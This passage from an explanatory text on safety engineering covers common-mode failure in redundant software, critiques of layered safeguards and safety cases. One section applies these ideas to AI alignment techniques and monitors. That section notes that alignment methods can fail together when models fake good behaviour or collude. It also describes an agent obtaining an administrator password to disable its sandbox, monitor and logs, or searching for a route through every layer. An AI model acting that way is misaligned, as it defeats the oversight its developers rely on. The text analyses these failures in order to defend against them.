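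The common faults involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching at one of them does not explain this. Some of the mistakes were easy for a capable person to make. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several mistakes that also appeared in other people's programs.

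Redundancy still improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, reports an average failure rate of 0.00004 for three programs voting together, nearly twenty times better than a single program. With independent failures, the rate would have been roughly 0.000001.

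Knight and Leveson wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students had attacked the experiment. The critics, whom the reply quotes at length, objected that the classroom programmers had followed a casual process and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and cited their own six-version experiment, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

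Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is irrelevant, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the six-version experiment had tested for independence. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which likewise found that failures were not independent. Those programs were built by a method close to the one Knight and Leveson's critics recommended, and one of the critics took part in the study.

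One critic raised a stronger objection, that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of versions make a similar mistake. If they fail in different ways, the voting program can at least detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer has still failed. Whether that matters depends on what the system controls. They had described railway signalling around Gothenburg in Sweden, where two programs ran side by side and the lights turned red if the results differed. Stopping a train is usually safe, so only a mistake common to both programs is dangerous there. An interceptor missile has no similarly safe response to a disagreement, so failing to produce an answer can also be dangerous.

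The experiment used small programs, about 1,000 lines at most, and Knight and Leveson accepted that its result might not apply to other programs. They did not conclude that N-version programming never works. But after their experiment, anyone who wants to multiply the failure rates of separately written programs has to show that the programs fail independently.

### Why separate work is not enough

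It may seem odd that people who never spoke to each other should produce failures that coincide. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this follows from some inputs being harder than others. For each input, let θ be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all the inputs the system meets, this gives

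chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

Simple multiplication gives the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, that a tenth of all programs fail on each hard input, and that no program fails on any other input. A single program then fails 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time. Multiplying the failure rates of two programs gives a 0.000001 chance that they fail together, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a hundred times higher. If one program has failed, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other fails is 0.1, not 0.001.

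Eckhardt and Lee calculated that a system of five versions with a majority vote would fail about 100 times less often than a single version. Assuming independence, the predicted improvement was more than 100,000 times. To fail less than once in a billion runs, the system would need seventeen versions instead of five. They had no data on how hard real inputs were and chose the distribution for illustration, so these figures are not estimates for any actual system. In their model, adding versions also makes a wrong majority more likely on any input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong.

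The formula describes an average over many possible pairs of programs, so two particular programs may fail on quite different inputs. A company can make this more likely by having the teams use different methods, but keeping the teams apart does not ensure it.

The question has become practical again because AI has made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. If the same model writes all the versions, they may all contain the same misreading of the specification. They could vary less than those written by 27 students.

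A company can measure how often its versions fail together when failure rates are moderate, as Knight and Leveson did. At the much lower rates that aviation needs, nobody can run enough tests to see the double failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for such systems, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

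### What the Swiss cheese model leaves out

The most familiar picture of layered protection in safety engineering is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each slice is a safeguard, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The model shows why several imperfect safeguards can protect better than one, and why an investigator should look beyond the last person who made a mistake.

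The Swiss cheese model does not give the chance that the holes in its slices line up. One fault can put a hole in the same place in several safeguards, as a stuck gauge did in four of them at Buncefield. Weak management can do this throughout a plant, for example by letting the maintenance budget run down. A reader who imagines that the holes are scattered at random can easily miss this and conclude that adding safeguards always helps.

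The Swiss cheese picture also wrongly suggests that the slices don't affect each other. When the DC-10's engine failed, its fragments destroyed the systems that should have kept the aircraft under control. The picture also has no obvious place for accidents in which no part has broken, which STPA was designed to find. An added safeguard can itself start an accident, but the picture treats a slice as harmless at worst.

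### When an extra safeguard adds danger

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow thought safety devices could make matters worse, because each one adds parts, connections and possible surprises, and may encourage people to take more risk.

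One of his examples was Fermi 1, a demonstration reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium. Below the core were metal guides to spread out molten fuel if the core melted, and a thin zirconium lining protected the guides from the heat, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. In October 1966, some of the zirconium came loose and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and two fuel assemblies began to melt. The operators shut the reactor down by hand after radiation alarms sounded, and there was no abnormal release.

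There had been some warning. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, workers had measured unusually high sodium temperatures above some assemblies that June and August. The lining was there to guard against a complete loss of coolant flow. Engineers later decided that such a loss could not happen, and they did not replace the missing pieces.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) uses the case to illustrate Perrow's argument and says that the accident permanently disabled the reactor. However, the reactor restarted three years and nine months later, according to *Fermi*, a history by the regulator, the NRC. The damage was less lasting than critics of redundancy sometimes suggest, but the accident is still a clear case of a safeguard causing the kind of damage it was meant to limit.

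Dulac and co-authors find Perrow's case against redundancy compelling but his pessimism unjustified. They think he was wrong to treat redundancy as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove hazards and simplify designs, as Kletz recommended, or separate parts so that failures spread more slowly, and these changes often reduce complexity.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, extended the argument to people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure. One of the extra guards might be working with the attackers, each guard might make less effort, believing somebody else would act, and managers might take more risks because they felt better protected, an effect called risk compensation.

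Sagan used invented figures to show how less effort per guard could cancel the benefit of a larger force. In his example, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop the attack, two guards are 84 per cent effective, five are about 56 per cent effective, and six are useless.

*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a published reply, shows how much this depends on the subtraction. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force's effectiveness reaches about 92 per cent at five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rises to almost 100 per cent and stays there well past fifteen guards. Bunn adds that a larger force can also improve each guard's performance. It can require two people to be present for every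 critical task, which makes betrayal harder, and guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. He agrees with Sagan that guards are not interchangeable parts, but no public data showed which curve was right, so he proposed collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in.

There is also evidence that redundancy works. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied air traffic control, aircraft carriers and other hazardous operations that they said had very few serious accidents, and they gave extensive redundancy as one reason. Dulac and colleagues doubt that these cases refute Perrow's argument. They say air traffic control is loosely coupled, because controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the sky into sectors, which usually leaves time to correct a mistake. They also say that landings on aircraft carriers have a fairly high accident rate.

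Civil aviation is a better argument for redundancy. Airliners depend on it almost everywhere, and a 747 can fly fairly safely on one of its four engines. Downer notes that critics object to how engineers and regulators account for redundancy in their calculations, and rarely to redundancy itself. All these cases seem to support that view. A second safeguard is usually worth having if it is simple and does not interfere with the first, but the company has to show how much protection it adds.

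### Do AI alignment techniques fail together?

AI developers increasingly describe their protections as defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether the layers fail independently. If ten techniques each failed with probability 0.1 and their failures were independent, all ten would fail in one case in ten billion. If they always failed in the same conditions, the probability of all ten failing would be 0.1.

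Dung and Mai looked at seven alignment techniques, methods meant to stop AI systems from causing harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and training moves the model towards the outputs they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI model does the judging. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to teach a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems and uses their combined work to train a stronger one. Representation engineering finds and changes the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed design that would explain and predict but pursue no goals.

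For each technique, they asked whether seven conditions could make it fail. They reasoned from published work and ran no experiments. Their summary table gives these results:

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
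| A model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad bad behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

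RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share nearly every weakness in the table that any of them has. They are also the easiest to add to existing training methods. A developer that used all three could count three layers but have little more protection than one provides. Dung and Mai think debate and representation engineering would make a better pair because their weaknesses mostly differ, although as far as they knew, nobody had yet built debate into a leading model. That pair would still share the last weakness in the table.

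The ratings are rough, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory and uncertain. Their table lists iterated amplification as safe from faked good behaviour and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also count extreme ability as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text, but the table has a question mark there. Even a perfect table of this kind would not give a value for β, because two techniques can both be vulnerable to deception and still fail on different models. The table is most useful as a list of shared weaknesses to test for.

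The study leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and other controls that operate around a model. Developers rely on these controls when training fails, so their independence matters at least as much.

### Shared causes in AI systems

An agent and its monitor may fail together if they come from the same model family. They may have learned from much of the same data, so the monitor may miss a harmful action that the agent treats as harmless. A monitor from another developer may help, but it can still make mistakes on the same difficult cases, as students at two universities did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

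Suppose two monitors each miss 5 per cent of harmful actions. If their misses were independent, 0.25 per cent of harmful actions would get past both. But suppose 90 per cent of harmful actions are easy to recognise, and each monitor misses 1 per cent of those and 41 per cent of the rest. Each monitor's overall miss rate is still 5 per cent, but about 1.7 per cent of harmful actions get past both, nearly seven times the independent figure. The developer can detect this by checking how many of the actions missed by one monitor are also missed by the other. In this example it would be about a third, compared with 5 per cent if the monitors were independent.

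Common infrastructure is easier to overlook, because it may not appear in any description of the safeguards. A sandbox, a monitor and the log investigators would later read may all run on the same servers under one administrator's password. An agent that obtains the password can disable all three. A single network fault might stop the monitor from receiving data and its alarm from reaching anybody. The developer may also have designed every layer around the same list of expected attacks, so an attack missing from the list gets past them all.

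Unlike volcanic ash, an AI agent can also search for a way through the safeguards. Bunn makes a similar point about guarding nuclear sites, where an intelligent attacker may think of a method the designers did not. If a capable agent tries many approaches, it may find the rare case in which every layer fails, so the average failure rate on ordinary tests is a poor measure of the danger. An agent and a monitor that can communicate might even cooperate, and calculations based on chance failures don't account for that.

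### A procedure for reviewing independence

A reviewer who did not design the safeguards can work through the following steps, which apply to a petrol tank or an AI system. They are best done before anyone multiplies the safeguards' failure probabilities together.

1. List everything each safeguard needs in order to work, including sensors, power, software, networks, passwords, instructions and people. Take the list from the equipment as it is now, and check it with the people who use and maintain it. Do the same for the initiating event.

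2. Compare the lists and mark whatever appears more than once. Nuclear engineers look for similarities in design, hardware, function, installation, maintenance and environment. For AI systems, add the model family, training data, test cases and administrator accounts.

3. Ask what would happen to every safeguard if each shared item failed. Then ask whether the failure of one safeguard could damage another, as the DC-10's engine did, or whether a safeguard could start an accident of its own, as the lining at Fermi 1 did.

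4. Remove the shared item where this is practicable, for example by giving the alarm its own sensor or running the monitor on servers that the agent cannot reach. Check that the change has not added a new connection between the safeguards.

5. Put a figure on the dependence that remains. For similar channels this can be a beta factor. Repeat the calculation with a figure two or three times as high, and if the system then misses its target, treat the claim of independence as unproven. If one failure would certainly disable both safeguards, count them as one.

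6. Test the safeguards together. Disconnect the shared power supply or network and see what still works. Give two monitors the same difficult cases and count how often both fail. Bunn recommends that people independent of the guard force design its exercises, because the guards are unlikely to look hard for evidence that they shirk.

7. Repeat the review after any change to the equipment, the software, the maintenance contractor or the model. A developer that replaces its monitor with a newer model from the agent's own family has changed the independence of the two, even if the new monitor scores better by itself.

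## Write the safety case

By this stage a company has a hazard study, a risk calculation, an independence review and many test records. It writes a safety case to join them into one argument that people outside the design team can follow and dispute. It has to state exactly what it claims and why each piece of evidence supports the claim.

### The parts of the argument

In the mid-1990s, companies normally wrote a safety case as one long report. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid say in *Safety Case Development* that they always had to annotate and cross-reference these reports before they could see the argument. The argument was often convincing, but sometimes only a few engineers knew the assumptions behind it.

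Their solution was to draw the argument as a tree, using what became Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim is at the top, and lines lead down through narrower claims to the evidence. The consultancy Adelard developed a similar notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), in the same decade. Both notations draw on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed how people argue for conclusions they cannot prove. For example, a test record shows only that a valve closed on the days it was tested. To conclude that it will close next year, a company also needs a reason to think those tests reliably indicate how the valve will behave, which Toulmin called a warrant.

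A claim (a goal in GSN) is a statement that is either true or false. Its context specifies the system, use and setting the claim covers. The inference (a strategy in GSN, an argument in CAE) explains why the sub-claims, if true, establish the claim above them. Evidence (a solution in GSN) includes test results and inspection records. An assumption is something the case relies on without supporting it.

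*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises the six steps that Tim Kelly, one of GSN's developers, recommended for building the tree from the top down. The writer states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it and records what the strategy relies on. The writer then sets out the sub-claims and repeats these steps for each one. The sixth step ends a branch when evidence can support its claim directly.

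### A small case for the petrol tank

The following case uses the petrol tank from the earlier worked example, with its gauge, separate alarm and automatic trip. The evidence is invented.

| Label | GSN element | Content |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal (top claim) | The risk of a fatal fire after a gauge failure on Tank 1 is no more than 10 in a million a year |
| C1 | Context | Tank 1 as inspected this year, storing petrol and filled by pipeline at up to 600 cubic metres an hour |
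| S1 | Strategy | Multiply the gauge's failure rate by the chance that each safeguard fails, that the vapour ignites and that someone is present |
| J1 | Justification | An independence review found no sensor, power supply or maintenance crew in common |
| G2 | Goal | The gauge fails no more than 0.1 times a year |
| Sn1 | Solution | Fault log for seven identical gauges over ten years, showing two failures |
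| G3 | Goal | The alarm and operator fail to stop the filling no more than 1 time in 10 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Fifty unannounced drills, from sensor to closed valve, with one failure |
| G4 | Goal | The automatic trip fails no more than 1 time in 100 |
| Sn3 | Solution | Failure data showing 0.02 failures a year, and records of annual tests in which the valve closed fully |
| A1 | Assumption | Vapour ignites 1 time in 10, and someone is present half the time |

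Multiplying the figures gives 5 in a million a year, which is within the target. CAE would use the same reasoning, but with claims, an argument and evidence instead of goals, a strategy and solutions.

A reader can see at once that nothing supports the ignition figure in A1. This matters because the tank would miss its target if the true figure were 0.5. A reader could easily overlook the same number in an appendix to a long report.

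A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the case. Suppose a reviewer who has read about Buncefield points out that the crew could leave the trip disabled after its annual test. The test records would still show no failures, because the valve closed during every test. If the crew made this mistake after 1 test in 50 and nobody noticed until the next test, the trip's failure probability would rise from 0.01 to about 0.03. The risk would then be about 15 in a million a year, which exceeds the target.

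The depot answers the reviewer's doubt by changing the equipment, since replying that its crew is well trained would not settle it. The depot fits an interlock that keeps the tank's inlet valve shut whenever the trip is disabled. An inspector then disables the trip and confirms that a delivery cannot start. The writer adds the interlock and the inspector's result to the case, and keeps the objection on record beside its answer. Since the interlock can fail too, the crew must test it every year.

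Hawkins would say that the reviewer's objection undercuts the case, because it attacks the link between the test records and the claim. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim itself is false, such as a log showing that the trip was out of action for three months last year.

G1 covers only one sequence of events. A full case for the tank needs similar claims for its other hazards, and a reason to think the list of hazards is complete. Hawkins illustrates this with an insulin pump. The writer argues that the pump is safe because the company has dealt with every hazard in its log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. But experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials, so the pump could harm someone even if every statement about the three listed hazards is true. The writer adds the allergy, examines how the company compiled the log, and sets up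 a way for users to report new hazards.

Hawkins also recommends separating the argument that a hazard is under control from the argument for trusting the evidence. The test crew's qualifications are a reason to believe the records in Sn3, but they do not stop petrol from overflowing. Cases that mix the two tend to become long and rambling, and readers lose track of how the company controls the risk.

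### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield, who worked on CAE at Adelard, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI have developed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. They describe it in a series of reports, most recently *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025).

Writers using Assurance 2.0 build the argument from six types of block. Each reasoning block connects a claim to its sub-claims and can include a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the reasoning is sound. In the tank example, the multiplication is sound only if the safeguards fail independently, so independence would be a sideclaim with its own evidence rather than a short justification beside the strategy. Bloomfield and Rushby say such conditions are often the main source of doubt.

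Evidence enters the argument in two steps. The writer first states what somebody measured, for example that the valve closed in all of the last ten tests. A separate step then argues for the useful claim, that the valve will close when the tank is about to overflow. To judge how well a result E distinguishes between a true claim C and a false one, an assessor can use

log [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)]

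Suppose a crew tests the sensor but never moves the valve. The test is as likely to succeed with a seized valve as with a working one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result is no evidence about the valve. If the crew closes the valve completely, a successful test might be 99 times as likely with a working valve as with a seized one.

Assessors then look for defeaters. The writer must answer each one, or accept it as a remaining doubt and show that its risk is negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment. The standard is demanding, but it depends on someone's judgement of what is credible. An assessor who misunderstood the padlock at Buncefield, as the contractor apparently did, would have had no reason to ask what happened when it was missing.

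### The chance that the argument is wrong

A risk calculation gives the risk on the condition that the calculation and everything behind it are sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that they are not:

total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if it is unsound × chance it is unsound)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in a million a year. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw in the case, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if there were one. The total is

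(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. More than 90 per cent of this comes from the possibility that the case is wrong.

If the company refined its calculation until the claimed risk was 1 in a billion, the total would fall only from 11 to 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw would instead cut the total to about 6 in a million. A company that claims a very low risk should therefore focus on finding mistakes in the argument, or on making the system less dangerous if the argument is wrong.

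The company can calculate how much some flaws would raise the risk. The tank's risk is 5 in a million if the alarm and the gauge have separate sensors, and 50 in a million if they share one. If there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody has misread the wiring and the sensor is shared, the total risk is 9.5 in a million, just within the target of 10. At 12 per cent, it is 10.4 in a million, which misses the target. The risk from a flaw that nobody has thought of is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that any figure for it is little more than a guess.

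They have somewhat better evidence for how often arguments are flawed. Using a statistical model from earlier research, they estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though they know a patient's life may depend on the calculation. Neither figure measures flaws in safety cases, but given both, a 1 per cent chance that an argument is flawed seems not especially pessimistic.

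Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into theory, model and calculation. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release 4 to 8 megatons, and it released 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed.

Their main example is the safety of particle accelerators. Before an American accelerator called RHIC began operating, physicists calculated that the risk of it creating a kind of matter able to destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps. Even with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent. After RHIC had run for five years, two other researchers found a flaw. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of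 safety, although nobody would have survived to observe its destruction. The corrected estimate was even lower, below 1 in a trillion a year, but the flaw showed that experts could overlook a serious gap in an important argument.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary risks, a flaw in the case might just as well mean that the risk is lower than claimed. But when a case claims a risk of 1 in a billion, the true risk could be much higher and can only be slightly lower.

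Ord and colleagues say that a second, independent argument reduces the risk from a flaw in the first. This is their answer to those who might object that no safety case could be good enough, because every argument could be flawed. Suppose the company in the example above finds another argument for the same conclusion, also with a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, and that the risk stays at 1 in a million if either argument is sound. If the flaws are independent, the total risk falls from 11 to about 1.1 in a million. If the second argument is flawed in a tenth of the cases in which the first is, the total risk is about 2 in a million. As with safeguards, the company has to show that the two arguments do not share a mistake.

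### Calculating confidence from the argument

Some researchers have tried to calculate confidence from the structure of the argument. An assessor rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings, level by level, into a confidence value for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such methods for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of each claim from the claims it depends on. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which distinguish disbelief from a lack of information. One used weighted averages.

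Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each method's published example, then altered it to see whether the method would give an implausible answer. Nine of the twelve methods did. The other three could not be tested this way, because two had no worked example to reproduce and the third's example was unsuitable for altering.

With six of the nine, good evidence in one place could hide missing or contrary evidence elsewhere. Suppose, for example, that a case covers 21 hazards, and the company is 99 per cent confident that it has controlled each of 20 but has no evidence about the last. If the last counts as zero, the average confidence is 94 per cent, which looks respectable even though that hazard could destroy the plant.

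These counterexamples show that the methods can fail, but not how often. Graydon and Holloway argue that the people proposing a method must prove that it works, and they found little such proof. For one method, 31 master's students had rated some arguments. Their ratings differed from the method's by about as much as from their own when they repeated the exercise. But the researchers had used the same students' answers to set up the method, so this was a weak test. For another method, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and the other eight were neutral, but none of the 21 had data on whether the method was accurate.

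Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate confidence in a safety case's top claim by multiplying the confidence in each sub-claim, or by adding up the doubts about the sub-claims and subtracting the total from 100 per cent. With 99 per cent confidence in each of 21 sub-claims, the first method gives 81 per cent and the second 79 per cent. They no longer recommend either method for general use, because the result is always very low and barely reflects the structure of the argument.

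Their new method takes account of why a claim has several sub-claims. When each covers a different hazard, a weakness in any one leaves a gap, but two that address the same concern in different ways can strengthen each other. Suppose a closure test and a separate inspection would each justify 90 per cent confidence that a valve works, and either is enough by itself. Confidence is then at least 90 per cent, and 99 per cent if their errors are independent. Multiplying the two confidence levels as though both checks were necessary would give 81 per cent.

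Bloomfield and Rushby say the new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. That removes one objection but does not show that the figures are accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that numbers can mislead, and cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on low risk estimates despite engineers' serious worries about its seals in cold weather. They also mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Bloomfield (2024) says the figures are for exploring trade-offs rather than giving a verdict. The evaluators give the verdict in a written statement that they judge the system safe or unsafe. An assessor could therefore use a confidence figure to find the weakest part of a case, but the figure is not a good enough reason to approve the case.

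### How safety cases go wrong

In a 2008 article, *Are "Safety Cases" Working?*, Kelly described seven ways in which safety cases fail:

- An apologetic case explains away a known defect because a redesign would cost too much. The depot might write that the trip sometimes sticks but an operator can always close the valve by hand.
- A document-centred case exists because the company needs a document, and nobody has worked out a convincing argument.
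- An approximation to the truth leaves out the awkward details, for example by stating that all hazards are under control and referring readers to a log where several are still open.
- A prescriptive case has become routine, with a great deal of detail that does not add up to an argument.
- Shelf-ware is a case that nobody opens again once it is finished.
- An imbalance of skills means that the company has people who can write a case but nobody able to challenge it.
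- The illusion of pictures is the false confidence that people get from a large, colourful diagram.

The last of these is a warning about GSN from one of its developers. A company can use the notation to diagram a weak argument as neatly as a strong one.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who investigated the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, lists similar faults in military safety cases, including shelf-ware, excessive length and a prior assumption of safety (Haddon-Cave, 2017). In slides from a conference of railway signal engineers (IRSE, 2019), a safety manager asks for evidence throughout a project but still collects most of it in the last weeks or even days. By then, changing the design is usually expensive, so the writer is under pressure to produce an apologetic case.

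These accounts do not show how often each fault occurs. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues counted errors of reasoning in three real safety cases. One supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, and another covered an underground store for radioactive waste in Switzerland. The third was a preliminary case for managing all European airspace as one system. Two reviewers read each case separately, then agreed on which of their objections were valid.

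| Fallacy | Aircraft spacing | Waste store | European airspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Fallacious use of language | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Omission of key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fallacy of composition | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 2 | 14 |

"Using the wrong reasons" means offering evidence that does not bear on the claim. The aircraft spacing case gave four reasons to think the design of the pilots' training was valid. Three of them were only that somebody had specified various parts of the training, which could be true even if the specification was bad. This mistake is easy to make in a safety case because a company usually has plenty of documents showing that it has planned something.

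The fallacy of composition is assuming that a system is safe because each of its parts is. The European airspace case included arguments that each region was safe, but did not cover what might go wrong when controllers in one region hand an aircraft over to the next.

The totals make the aircraft spacing case look worse than it was, because 15 of its 16 wrong reasons were the same inference repeated. Reviewer A noted the first few and ignored the rest, while Reviewer B marked every one. This partly explains why they agreed on only 4 of the 29 fallacies. But each also found two cases of misleading language, and none matched. A single reviewer would probably have missed a good deal.

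Greenwell and colleagues chose these three cases from eight because a reader without specialist knowledge could follow them, so the results do not give a rate for safety cases in general. They judged only the reasoning, not whether the aircraft or the waste store would be safe. They then compiled a list of 33 fallacies for writers and reviewers to check, and planned experiments to test whether using it improves reviews.

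### The dispute over whether safety cases work

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, criticized safety cases in a 2011 paper. Her main concern was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will probably find reasons to think so. She also pointed out that there had been few rigorous studies of whether safety cases work.

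Wilkinson accepted both points in a review of Leveson's *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. He had spent ten years in the British offshore regulator and argued that the remedy for confirmation bias is a competent regulator who challenges each case. He thought Leveson had largely ignored this, and that Britain and Australia already followed most of her recommendations. The misleading safety cases in his own 2002 paper support both Leveson and him to some extent, because companies had written them but regulators had noticed the problems.

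They disagreed most sharply about accident rates. Leveson had written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that published data, such as HSE's statistics for the North Sea, did not support the claim. But he quoted no accident rates himself and noted that HSE's statistics began only in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime did.

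Such data can show whether accidents became more or less common while the regime was in force, but not what changed when it began. Even a longer series would not isolate the effect of safety cases, because the government also changed the regulator after Piper Alpha and companies spent heavily on new equipment. Comparisons between industries have a similar problem, because governments often require safety cases where the work is already dangerous. A high accident rate may therefore be the reason for the requirement rather than its result.

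Injury rates are also a poor guide to the risk of disaster. Wilkinson notes that they do not correlate with the control of fires and explosions, since a platform can have few falls but badly maintained gas pipes. Disasters themselves are too rare for a count of them to show quickly whether a reform worked. If one happened every 20 years on average before a reform, and the reform had no effect, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of no disaster in the next 20 years. That chance would fall to 5 per cent only over a period of about 60 years.

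The offshore data therefore do not show whether safety cases increased or reduced accidents. Wilkinson thought Leveson should have given more weight to a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before, though others doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Vectra was reviewing perceived benefits and disadvantages, so its findings are better evidence that people found safety cases useful than that safety cases prevented accidents.

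Habli, Alexander and Hawkins similarly complain in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that the whole field has spent decades researching notations, software and formal logic, but has done very little research on whether safety cases are worth the effort. All three work at the University of York, where GSN originated, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the lack of evidence. The main study of safety cases' effectiveness relied on earlier literature and interviews. Better evidence is hard to gather because companies usually keep their safety cases confidential, and few would pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without.

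Habli and colleagues want to find out whether a safety case does more good than another use of the same effort, and how. They think it is pointless to ask whether safety cases have any effect, because a safety case at least takes money and time from other safety activities. Engineers may benefit mainly from working out the argument, because doing so makes them understand their system better. If so, a company that uses software to write its safety cases may lose most of the benefit.

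## Challenge the safety case before relying on it

Confirmation bias, which Leveson warned about, makes it hard for the writer of a safety case to find its mistakes, so other people have to look for them. Two other organisations had that job for the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, and both signed off a safety case with errors that the aircraft's crews and mechanics could have pointed out.

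### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft and turned towards its patrol area over Afghanistan. *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an account by the consultancy Aerossurance, gives the timeline. Eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew reported warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressurised hull. The crew sent a Mayday and turned for Kandahar, but their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards, a Harrier pilot flying above reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

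A Royal Air Force (RAF) board of inquiry identified the probable physical cause. The government then asked Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to examine the wider reasons, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to design decisions made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

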